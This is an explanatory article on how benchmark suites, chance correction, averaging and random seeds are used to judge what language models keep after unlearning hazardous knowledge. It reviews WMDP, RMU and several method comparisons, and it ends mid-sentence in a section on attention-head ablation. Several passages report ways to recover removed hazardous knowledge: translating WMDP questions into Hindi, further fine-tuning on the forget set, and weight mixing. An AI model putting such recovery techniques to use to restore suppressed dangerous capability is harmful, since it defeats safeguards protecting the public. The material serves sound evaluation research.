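# How benchmark suites and random seeds are used to measure what a language model keeps after unlearning or safeguarding

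## What is measured, with which tests, and where random variation enters

Large language models are trained on very large amounts of text, from which they learn to continue text, rewrite it and answer questions on almost any subject. The training text includes harmful material, so a model that can explain how yeast ferments may also be able to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Developers and researchers therefore look for ways to remove one ability and leave the others in place. They can filter the training data, confine the ability to a module that they later remove, adjust the weights of a finished model (the numbers that training sets), or put a safeguard around the model. Adjusting a finished model so that it loses particular data or knowledge is called machine unlearning. All of these interventions raise the same measurement problem.

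Every intervention is supposed to reduce the target ability, which the developer wants to remove or restrict, while preserving the retained ability, meaning everything else the model could do. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes both goals in its definition of unlearning, in which the developer erases the influence of a forget set, data that stand for the target ability, and maintains the model's usefulness on unrelated tasks. Researchers use a separate retain set, which stands for what the model should keep, both to steer the procedure and to test the result. Either goal is trivial to meet alone, since overwriting the weights with random numbers would remove the hazardous knowledge completely and doing nothing would keep every other ability.

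Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model keeps after unlearning or safeguarding. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and a suite is a collection of benchmarks. Some researchers also repeat their experiments with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and changing it changes the random parts of a run, such as the order of the training examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, lists testing for retained ability as one of the areas the field has neglected. Unlearning benchmarks often include their own measures of usefulness, which may not match the tests developers run before a release.

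### Which models to compare

Measuring what a model keeps requires, at minimum, comparing its scores before and after unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) applied the unlearning method LLMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with eight billion weights. The target was the knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on material that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 71.0% to 3.0%, though translating them into Hindi brought it back to 37.4%. Accuracy also fell from 65.1% to 51.2% on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 school and professional subjects, and the model's score on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of ten, fell from 8.07 to 5.17. These results support the claim that LLMU removes the target knowledge, at least for the questions as originally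 worded, but contradict the claim that the model keeps its other abilities.

A benchmark gives weaker evidence of what a model keeps if researchers used it to choose settings than if they ran it only at the end. Doshi and Stickland searched through settings and saved versions of the model until one scored below 20% on the target test, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. Its scores of 51.2% on MMLU and 5.17 on MT-Bench are just above the minimums, so they partly reflect where the search stopped.

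Another difficulty is that some of the model's original ability may have come from the data that the developer wants to remove. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a developer who trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without authorization and must now remove them. If those solutions improved the model's mathematics in general, removing their influence should lower its mathematics score, and an unchanged score would be a warning sign. The better baseline is a reference model, which the developer trains in the same way on everything except the forget set.

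Yoon and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the remainder of D without F. Unlearning succeeds approximately when

Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ,

where Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model retrained on R, Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is a tolerance. L stands for the probability distribution over all the models that a procedure might produce. Distributions appear in the formula because training is random, and two runs on the same data with different seeds give different models. Setting one unlearned model beside one reference model therefore means drawing a sample of one from each distribution.

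Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model from scratch. Producing the reference takes little computation only when the forget set is added late in training. In TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, researchers fine-tune (further train) a finished model on those authors and then try to remove some of them, so the reference requires only one more short run. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, report that training a one-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU takes roughly ten minutes. MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, also has a retrained reference. WMDP has none because hazardous knowledge does not correspond to a well-defined part of the training data. RWKU, which targets real-world knowledge about well-known entities, also lacks one. Yoon and colleagues conclude that these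 last two benchmarks measure suppression rather than deletion.

The late-entry design has its own drawback. Further training can by itself make a model lose earlier abilities, as *SoK* points out, so it becomes hard to tell how much of a later loss comes from the unlearning. Reporting both comparisons helps. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, compares its unlearned models with a fine-tuned model and a retain-only reference on seven general benchmarks.

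### Five families of tests

Retained ability has no natural boundary, so researchers can only sample it. Most suites draw on five families of tests.

Commonsense reasoning is the family with the most benchmarks. In HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the model reads a short description of an event, taken from video captions or how-to articles, and must pick the true ending over three wrong ones written by a language model. People pick the right ending more than 95% of the time. PIQA (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) pairs a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk with a water bottle, with two solutions, only one of which is right. WinoGrande has sentences with a gap and two candidates to fill it. Its test answers are private, so *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, uses the 1,267 validation sentences.

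These tests usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to candidate texts, without having it write an answer. An item counts as correct if the right candidate has the highest probability. For WinoGrande, common testing software fills the gap with each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the words that follow it.

Reading tests give the model a passage to work from. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, collected yes/no questions people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, removed the last word from passages of unpublished novels. They kept only passages where people could guess the word after reading the whole passage but not after reading only the last sentence. LAMBADA offers no answer options, so the model has to produce the exact missing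 word.

Closed-book tests supply no passage, so the model has to answer from its weights. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) ran two standard question sets this way, TriviaQA, with questions from quiz-league websites, and Natural Questions, with questions from web searches. Both are marked by exact match, in which software lowercases the model's answer and the listed answer, strips articles and punctuation, and checks whether the two strings are identical. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that this rule had marked wrong and found that 38% were not real errors, because the wording differed, the list of right answers was incomplete, or nobody could have answered without more context. An intervention that made a model wordier could therefore lower its TriviaQA score even if the model had lost no knowledge.

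Many researchers run MMLU in place of these tests. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered four-option questions from practice exams in subjects from elementary mathematics to law. They count whichever of the letters A to D the model makes most probable as its answer. MMLU is a convenient but imperfect substitute, because picking an answer from a list is easier than recalling it and some subjects test calculation more than knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) raises the more serious objection that one of the four letters always gets the highest probability, even in a model that can no longer write a fluent sentence, so MMLU scores can make badly damaged models look better than they are. The paper keeps MMLU for comparison with older work but advises against using it to measure usefulness.

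Code tests mark a program by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the 164 Python problems of HumanEval by hand. The model receives the opening line of a function and a description of its task, and writes the rest. A solution counts only if it passes every unit test, and there are 7.7 of these per problem on average. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If the tester draws n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

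pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n, the plain share of attempts that pass. The value of k makes a large difference: Codex, the model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. MBPP is another set of short Python problems, and *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey of code generation, scores it in the same way.

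The standard test for mathematics is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model writes out its working, and the tester checks the final number.

The table gives the size of each test and the score that guessing would earn. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, supply the counts for HellaSwag, PIQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, as researchers commonly run them. (Hendrycks and colleagues originally counted 14,079 test questions in MMLU.)

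| Family | Benchmark | Format | Items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | Choose one of four endings | 10,042 | 25% |
| Commonsense | PIQA | Choose one of two solutions | 1,838 | 50% |
| Commonsense | WinoGrande | Choose one of two words for a gap | 1,267 | 50% |
| Reading | BoolQ | Yes or no, from a passage | about 3,200 | 50% (62% for always "yes") |
| Reading | LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 5,153 | near 0% |
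| Closed-book knowledge | TriviaQA | Short free answer | 11,313 | 0% |
| Closed-book knowledge | Natural Questions | Short free answer | 3,610 | 0% |
| Substitute for closed-book | MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 14,042 | 25% |
| Code | HumanEval | Write a Python function | 164 | 0% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Work out a number | 1,319 | 0% |

### Chance level

The last column matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a model can answer a share *a* of the questions and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score is

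s = a + (1 − a)/m, which gives a = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The assumption of random guessing is a simplification, since real models can often rule out one option or lean towards a wrong one, but it shows how guessing hides losses. Each percentage-point drop in the share of questions a model can answer lowers its score by three quarters of a point on a four-option test and by half a point on a two-option test. Corrected for guessing, the MMLU scores of 65.1% and 51.2% in Doshi and Stickland's example become 53.5% and 34.9%. The 13.9-point fall in score therefore corresponds to losing about a third of the questions that the model could answer.

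At a = 0 the score is 1/m, and losing knowledge can't lower it further. Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion weights scored at this chance level on MMLU. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of seven billion weights from scratch, which averaged 25.86% on the same test, where chance is 25%. An intervention could have removed everything those models had learned about the 57 subjects, and their MMLU scores would still have shown full retention.

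However, the average rose to 37.47% when Madaan and colleagues left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, so the models had learned something. Whether a test can detect a loss depends on its format as well as on the model. Gevers and colleagues found similar sensitivity to format in WinoGrande when they paraphrased its sentences so that the blank came last. Llama 2 7B dropped from 69% to 58%, which cut its margin over guessing from 19 points to 8.

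BoolQ needs special care because "yes" is the more common answer. A model that had lost all ability to read would still score about 62% if it always answered "yes". On tests without answer options the floor is zero, but a weak model can already score close to that. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues solved 4.10% of GSM8K, so an intervention could have lowered their score by at most about four points.

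A score far below chance can mean that the model failed to answer most questions, as the unlearned model did when it scored 3.0% on WMDP biology. It was right 59.4% of the time when it did answer, so it answered only about one question in twenty. Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters would have forced a choice on every question, and might have given a very different score for the same weights.

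### The macro-average

Researchers often summarize a suite by its macro-average, the unweighted mean of the benchmark scores: M = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_B)/B for B benchmarks. A loss of *d* points on a single benchmark lowers M by only d/B points.

A hypothetical model scores 78% on HellaSwag, 80% on BoolQ, 60% on TriviaQA, 45% on HumanEval and 64% on GSM8K, for a macro-average of 65.4%. After an intervention, the five scores are 78%, 81%, 60%, 33% and 65%. The model now solves over a quarter fewer coding problems, but the macro-average falls only two points, to 63.4%, a drop many readers would accept. One-point gains on BoolQ and GSM8K offset a little of the coding loss. Pooling all the questions instead of averaging the benchmark scores would hide that loss even more, because the 164 coding problems would be combined with some 26,000 others.

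The same problem occurs within MMLU. Doshi and Stickland report a macro-average over its 57 subjects, so if one subject fell from 60% to the chance level of 25%, the overall score would drop by only 35/57, or about 0.6 points. This matters because the abilities most at risk tend to be close to the target. A near-domain control tests harmless knowledge close to the target, such as school biology when the target is hazardous biology. It is useful only if researchers report its score separately.

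The macro-average also gives a point the same weight on every benchmark, even though points can represent different amounts of ability. By the guessing formula above, a point on PIQA represents twice as much ability as a point on GSM8K.

### Items and seeds

If a researcher repeated a whole study, the retained score would come out slightly different. Four things could cause the change:

- **Items.** The benchmark's questions are a sample from all the questions that its makers could have written, and another sample would give another score.
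- **Evaluation seed.** This number fixes the answers that the tester samples from the model, or the worked examples that the tester puts in the prompt.
- **Intervention seed.** This number fixes the chance elements of the intervention. Unlearning papers call it the unlearning seed.
- **Training seed.** This number fixes the initial weights and the order of the data when the developer trains the starting model.

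Item noise is the easiest of these to calculate, because one test run is enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger imaginary pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong and a share *p* is right, a single answer has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of *n* answers has standard error

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

A score of 45% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/164) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The standard error is 1.3 points for a score of 64% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, and 0.4 points for a score of 59% on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it is ±7.6 points for HumanEval, ±2.6 for GSM8K and ±0.8 for MMLU. Halving the width of any of these intervals takes four times as many questions.

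A single run of HumanEval could therefore fail to give clear evidence that a model has lost five points of coding ability. Finding no significant drop on such a small test is weak evidence that the model kept the ability, unless researchers have set a non-inferiority margin (the largest loss that still counts as keeping the ability) and can show that the loss is smaller.

The formula also sheds light on the invented model above. If the benchmarks are independent, the standard error of a macro-average is the square root of the summed squared standard errors, divided by B. For the five starting scores this comes to 0.84 points, and HumanEval alone contributes 85% of the variance. Treating the two test runs as independent, the two-point fall in the macro-average has a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points, so it could be noise. The twelve-point fall in coding has an interval of about ±10.5 and could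 not so easily be. Here the average conceals a loss that the separate score would have revealed. (Comparing the two models question by question usually narrows such intervals, since both face the same items.)

Miller's assumption that questions are independent often fails. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error in his example from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

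The evaluation seed matters whenever the model samples its answers. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller separates the variance due to sampling answers from the variance due to the choice of questions. He writes the variance of a score as (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where n is the number of questions, *x* is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance of its sampled answers to that question. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling answers accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the total by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half.

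Testers can also avoid sampling, either by scoring multiple-choice tests from the model's probabilities or by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses greedy decoding on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more unit tests, and gets one deterministic answer per problem. Miller advises against using greedy decoding just to reduce noise. In his example of a true/false test, it triples the variance that comes from the questions, which sampling more answers per question cannot reduce. It can also shift the average score.

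When the model answers each question once, the item standard error already includes the random variation in those answers. It does not include variation from the choice of worked examples in the prompt, which can raise or lower all the scores together. It also excludes variation from the intervention seed and the training seed, because both affect the weights before the test begins and the formula describes a single fixed set of weights. A standard error of 0.4 points on MMLU therefore can't be used to estimate how much the score varies between runs of an intervention.

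Some interventions involve more randomness than their descriptions suggest. RMU, the other unlearning method that Doshi and Stickland tried, pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random vector that changes with the seed. They report that training with both RMU and LLMU was highly stochastic, and that results varied a good deal between checkpoints even at the same settings. Lanyon and colleagues note that researchers usually run deterministic methods once, because the same starting model always leads to the same result. For random methods, they found that researchers commonly use three, five or ten intervention seeds, nearly always with a single starting model.

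Which seeds a researcher needs to vary depends on the claim. A developer who wants to show that one particular model kept its abilities can fix the weights and account only for variation from items and evaluation seeds. A claim that a *method* preserves general ability also covers runs that nobody has carried out yet, so the researcher has to vary the intervention seed. If the claim extends to other models, even ones with the same design and training data, the training seed has to vary as well. Of the four sources of variation, the training seed takes the most compute to repeat, because a new one can mean pretraining the model again, while collecting new answers requires only a test run.

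## The 2024 WMDP study, which paired a hazard test with general tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) set the usual pattern for testing the removal of hazardous knowledge. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and some twenty other institutions, released a public hazard test and an unlearning method, RMU. They judged the method by whether the hazard score fell while scores on two general tests, MMLU and MT-Bench, held steady. Until then, developers had mostly relied on private hazard evaluations that each covered a few routes to harm, so outside researchers had no shared test for comparing methods.

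The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The test is a proxy because a public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms one part of it.

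The researchers also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the withheld ones, at least for biology. A high WMDP score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since the model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan, or may exploit shortcuts in the answer options.

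### How RMU works

As text passes through a language model, each layer converts every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, and hands it to the next layer. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, spoils the activations on hazardous text so that later layers can't use them. It works as follows:

1. Pick a fairly early layer ℓ and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Draw a random vector **u** of length one and keep it fixed for the whole run.
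3. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far its activations at layer ℓ are from c·**u**, where c is a scaling number.
4. Run ordinary text through the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

In symbols, the training minimizes

L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

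L_forget = mean over tokens t in the forget text of ‖h(t) − c·**u**‖²,

L_retain = mean over tokens t in the retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where h(t) is the activation in the model under training, h₀(t) is the activation in the frozen copy and α sets the weight given to retention. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They changed weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. An earlier version of the method had steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further experiments indicated that the size of the activations did the work and their direction hardly mattered, so a random vector served just as well.

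RMU does not train the model on the WMDP questions. The biology forget set consists of the research papers on which the biology questions are based, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Li and colleagues did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the safety gain would justify the loss of general ability.

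The forget text only loosely matches the questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer appeared in the forget text. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that lowers the cybersecurity score must therefore often suppress knowledge that is not in its forget text, which increases the risk of damaging related abilities.

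The team collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set but instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU performed better with Wikitext because retain text that resembled the forget text tended to restore the removed knowledge. As a result, little in the training preserves the model's knowledge of harmless virology.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, with chance at 25%.

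| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The hazard scores fell most of the way to chance. After correction for guessing, the share of biology questions that Zephyr-7B could answer dropped from 52% to 8%. MMLU scores fell by one or two points. If the before and after tests are treated as independent, the 95% interval from item noise is a little over one point either side of each drop. Yi-34B's two-point loss is probably real, while the other two models' losses are borderline. Li and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin in advance, but all three models would have passed with a margin of 3.5 points.

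The MT-Bench results are less clear because the study's text and table disagree. Scores fall by 0.13 for Zephyr-7B and 0.54 for Yi-34B in the text, but by 0.23 and 0.06 in the table. Yi-34B is therefore either the more affected of the two models or almost unaffected, depending on which figures are correct.

The study also compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B, and RMU did better on every measure in the table above. The results for one of the older methods, SCRUB, show why a second control was useful. After SCRUB, the model still scored 51.2% on MMLU, a loss of seven points, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, meaning it could barely hold a conversation.

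#### Subjects close to the target

The overall MMLU score conceals much larger losses in particular subjects. Li and colleagues reported four of them separately as near-domain controls.

| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
| Yi-34B | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
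| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

The MMLU virology questions are introductory, yet Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B dropped to about chance on them after RMU. Even a fall of 26.5 points in this one subject lowers the overall MMLU score by less than half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU removes too much in this subject.

The 2024 WMDP study also treats the college biology and computer science scores as evidence of retention. This is harder to justify because college biology has only 144 questions, which gives Zephyr-7B's 4.9-point fall a 95% interval of about ±11 points. The result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of nearly 16 points.

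The team found the same spillover in a side experiment on harmless subjects. When they used RMU to remove two MMLU law subjects from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did less damage to a related subject, econometrics, where accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

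In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) made this kind of comparison systematically for twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, 100 × (before − after)/before, on WMDP and on three near-domain MMLU subjects. With RMU, accuracy fell by 48.4% on WMDP and 27.9% on the near-domain subjects. With a variant called Adaptive-RMU, the drops were 53.9% and 49.2%, so it was hardly selective. Several cruder methods ruined the model, and near-domain accuracy fell by 59%, roughly to chance. If that drop counts as losing all measured near-domain knowledge, RMU removed about half of that knowledge and Adaptive-RMU more than four fifths.

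#### Seeds, and what the controls leave out

The study gives one score per model and method, with no repeated runs and no error bars. RMU draws **u** at random, so another intervention seed would produce a different model, but readers can't tell from the published scores how different it would be. Li and colleagues also searched over layers, numbers of batches and values of α, and plotted WMDP and MMLU accuracy for the results of a search. If they used MMLU to help choose the settings, the final MMLU scores are somewhat too high.

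MMLU was a good control because it has the same four-option format as WMDP, so the same software can score both, and because some of its subjects are closely related to those targeted for unlearning. Li and colleagues also added MT-Bench because an unlearned model should still be able to converse and assist, which exam questions don't test.

However, the study included no code benchmark. Half of the unlearning used text from GitHub, so programming was an obvious ability to check. The study had no test of worked mathematics such as GSM8K and no closed-book test such as TriviaQA. MT-Bench includes a few coding and mathematics prompts, but the study reports only the overall grade. Unlearning can also destroy harmless knowledge that none of these tests covers.

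Researchers have kept pairing WMDP with general tests, often without MT-Bench. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) evaluates on Zephyr-7B, using WMDP to measure what the model should lose and MMLU to measure what it should keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same two tests and shows why at least one control is necessary. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget text badly, brought WMDP accuracy close to chance but also cut MMLU accuracy substantially.

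### Twelve methods re-examined in 2025

By 2025 there were many competitors to RMU, and researchers had compared them mainly by multiple-choice accuracy. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve of them again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the biology part of WMDP. They sorted the methods into three families:

- **Divergence-driven optimization** pushes the model's predictions on forget text away from those of the original. The best-known example is NPO (negative preference optimization), which treats the forget text as an answer the model should avoid. The other four are GradDiff, SimNPO and two versions of NPO with added protection against relearning.
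- **Representation misalignment** disrupts the internal activations. RMU belongs here, with RR, TAR and RMU+LAT.
- **Rejection-based unlearning** trains the model to decline, for example by answering "I don't know". This family consists of DPO, IDK+AP and ELM.

One example shows what multiple-choice scoring misses. After unlearning with either NPO or RMU, the model chose a wrong letter on a question about RNA viruses, which counts as successful removal. When asked to write an answer instead, the NPO model repeated one meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant sentence fragment. Fan and colleagues also examined the scores the models gave to the letters A to D. RMU had changed their order, while NPO had pushed all four close to zero. None of the four was then a likely next token for the NPO model, but the marking software still picked the highest.

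#### The added tests

To measure removal, Fan and colleagues had the model write an answer and had a second model judge whether it implied the correct one. Their name for this, open question answering, overstates the change because the prompt still lists the four options and includes two worked examples that show the model how to copy one out. The test checks whether the model can write down the right option, not whether it can recall the answer without seeing the options.

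The study measured retained ability with three multiple-choice tests and two that require written output. The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, MathQA (mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The written tests were GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. These five tests filled the gap in worked mathematics but still left out code and closed-book knowledge.

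#### How the rankings changed

The divergence-driven methods generally did best at removal on both multiple-choice questions and written answers. Rankings changed more among the lower-scoring methods. RMU and NPO, for example, had the same multiple-choice accuracy but clearly different scores on written answers. Rejection-based methods looked weak on multiple choice, where a model that has learned to decline must still pick a letter. Their written scores varied widely, with DPO scoring best among them.

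The ranking on retained ability changed much more. NPO and RMU were close on the multiple-choice average, but NPO fell far behind on GSM8K and IFEval. TAR, which extends RMU with protection against relearning, also lost heavily on the written tasks. DPO had no clear advantage over the divergence-driven methods on MMLU, but it stayed close to the original model on the written tasks. When Fan and colleagues averaged both formats and considered removal and retention together, representation misalignment came first and rejection second. Divergence came last, although it was the best family at removing knowledge.

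The size of these shifts is hard to state exactly because the paper presents most results as charts. It gives exact scores only for NPO, which scored 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU, and RMU, which scored 27% and 60%. The 14-point gap on MMLU doesn't fit easily with the statement that the two methods retained similar multiple-choice ability. Either MathQA and TruthfulQA narrowed the gap in the average, or the runs differed. If averaging explains the mismatch, MMLU alone would have shown much of NPO's damage.

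Fan and colleagues report no seeds, so small differences between methods next to each other in the ranking may not reappear in a rerun. One of the protected versions of NPO used GSM8K problems during unlearning, which makes GSM8K a poor test of what that method preserves.

#### Relearning and damage

In the paper's elicitation tests, 100 steps of further training on the forget set restored hazardous knowledge in most models. The divergence-driven methods generally resisted this better than RMU, but when the further training was on unrelated tasks, RMU could resist better than NPO, one of the divergence-driven methods.

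But a model can also resist relearning because unlearning damaged it. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, modest retraining restored 27 percentage points of WMDP accuracy to the RMU model, but at most about one point to models that unlearning had badly damaged. Elicitation tests, like the original hazard test, therefore need to be paired with a measure of retained ability.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

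Rankings like these require a judgement about how much lost ability to accept for a given amount of removal. If one method removes more and another keeps more, averaging the two scores ranks them by an arbitrary weighting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed bringing all methods to the same level of retention first and then comparing only removal.

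They do this by mixing weights. If θ₀ stands for the weights before unlearning and θ for the weights afterwards, the mixed model is

θ_mix = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. At α = 0 the model is the original, and at α = 1 it is fully unlearned. The tester finds the largest α at which the model still keeps a set share τ of its original retained score, then measures how much target knowledge remains. This requires no retraining, and in the experiments the scores changed fairly smoothly with α.

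Both scores use extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If three tokens of a ten-token answer are enough, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because it was the most robust when they tried to recover knowledge through hostile prompts, retraining and other attacks. Dorna and colleagues later found it among the most reliable of the measures they compared.

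The table shows the results of using four methods to remove 10% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B. The original model scored 0.83 on both retained and target data. A good method has a high retained score and a low target score.

| Method | Retained, raw | Target, raw | Retained, calibrated | Target, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
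| NPO | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The KL penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on retained data. In the raw scores, gradient ascent with this penalty removed more target knowledge than NPO but retained far less of the rest. Once both had been brought back to a retained score of 0.78, the penalized method ranked higher because it had less target knowledge left, 0.28 against 0.37. RMU had destroyed the model before this adjustment, and restoring retention also brought back nearly all of the target knowledge. Fan and colleagues reached a very different verdict on WMDP. Wang and colleagues tested their procedure only on TOFU, so the difference may reflect the benchmark and the settings as much as the method of comparison.

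Calibration still requires someone to judge how much loss is acceptable by choosing τ, which works much like a non-inferiority margin. The paper's main setting for Llama-2-7B was 90%. It states that the ranking stays the same at other values, but its results for removing 5% of the authors contradict this. As τ rises from 40% to 90%, plain gradient ascent drops from third to last among six methods, and NPO climbs from fourth to second. The matching is also imperfect. In the table above, gradient ascent ends at 0.70, although 90% of the original score would be 0.745.

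*SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods on Zephyr-7B until their average WMDP accuracies were within half a point of one another, near the 25% chance level, and then compared their MMLU scores. The paper's own method, also called SAUL, scored 54.2% ± 0.3 and a rival called BLUR scored 54.0% ± 0.4, not a meaningful difference. A method built to resist relearning scored only 41.4%. Some of the error bars are smaller than the 0.4-point standard error expected from the choice of test questions alone, so they probably show variation between runs.

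WMDP scores bottom out at chance level, so when two methods are matched there, one may have pushed unlearning much further than the other and lost MMLU accuracy as a result. Matching methods on retention avoids this problem.

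## Two studies of losses that common benchmarks missed

Comparing methods at equal retention works only if the retention benchmark covers the abilities that matter, and much of the WMDP research uses MMLU. Two studies show how much a model can lose while its MMLU score barely changes. One switches off small parts of a model and tests what remains on a wide suite of benchmarks. The other searches for harmless questions that an unlearned model answers badly.

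### Switching off attention heads

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, computes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the result to the activations that later layers receive. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks whether abilities such as arithmetic depend on a few of these heads. The researchers switch a head off by setting its output to zero and then rerun a benchmark. Finding the five most important heads one by one would take 5,120 such runs. They need only 100 or 200, because they switch off many heads at once:

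1. Draw up 100 or more configurations, each with between 1% and 5% of the heads off, so that every head is off about equally often.
2. Score the model under each configuration. For mathematics and code, this takes 100 questions from the benchmark of interest.
3. Estimate the effect of each head from these scores, and pick the five heads whose removal does the most harm.

The third step treats the scores as a linear system, y = Φx + ε. Here y lists the scores, Φ has a 1 wherever a configuration switches off a given head, x lists the unknown effects of the heads and ε is noise. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 equations, many different answers would fit. The researchers therefore choose the x that minimizes

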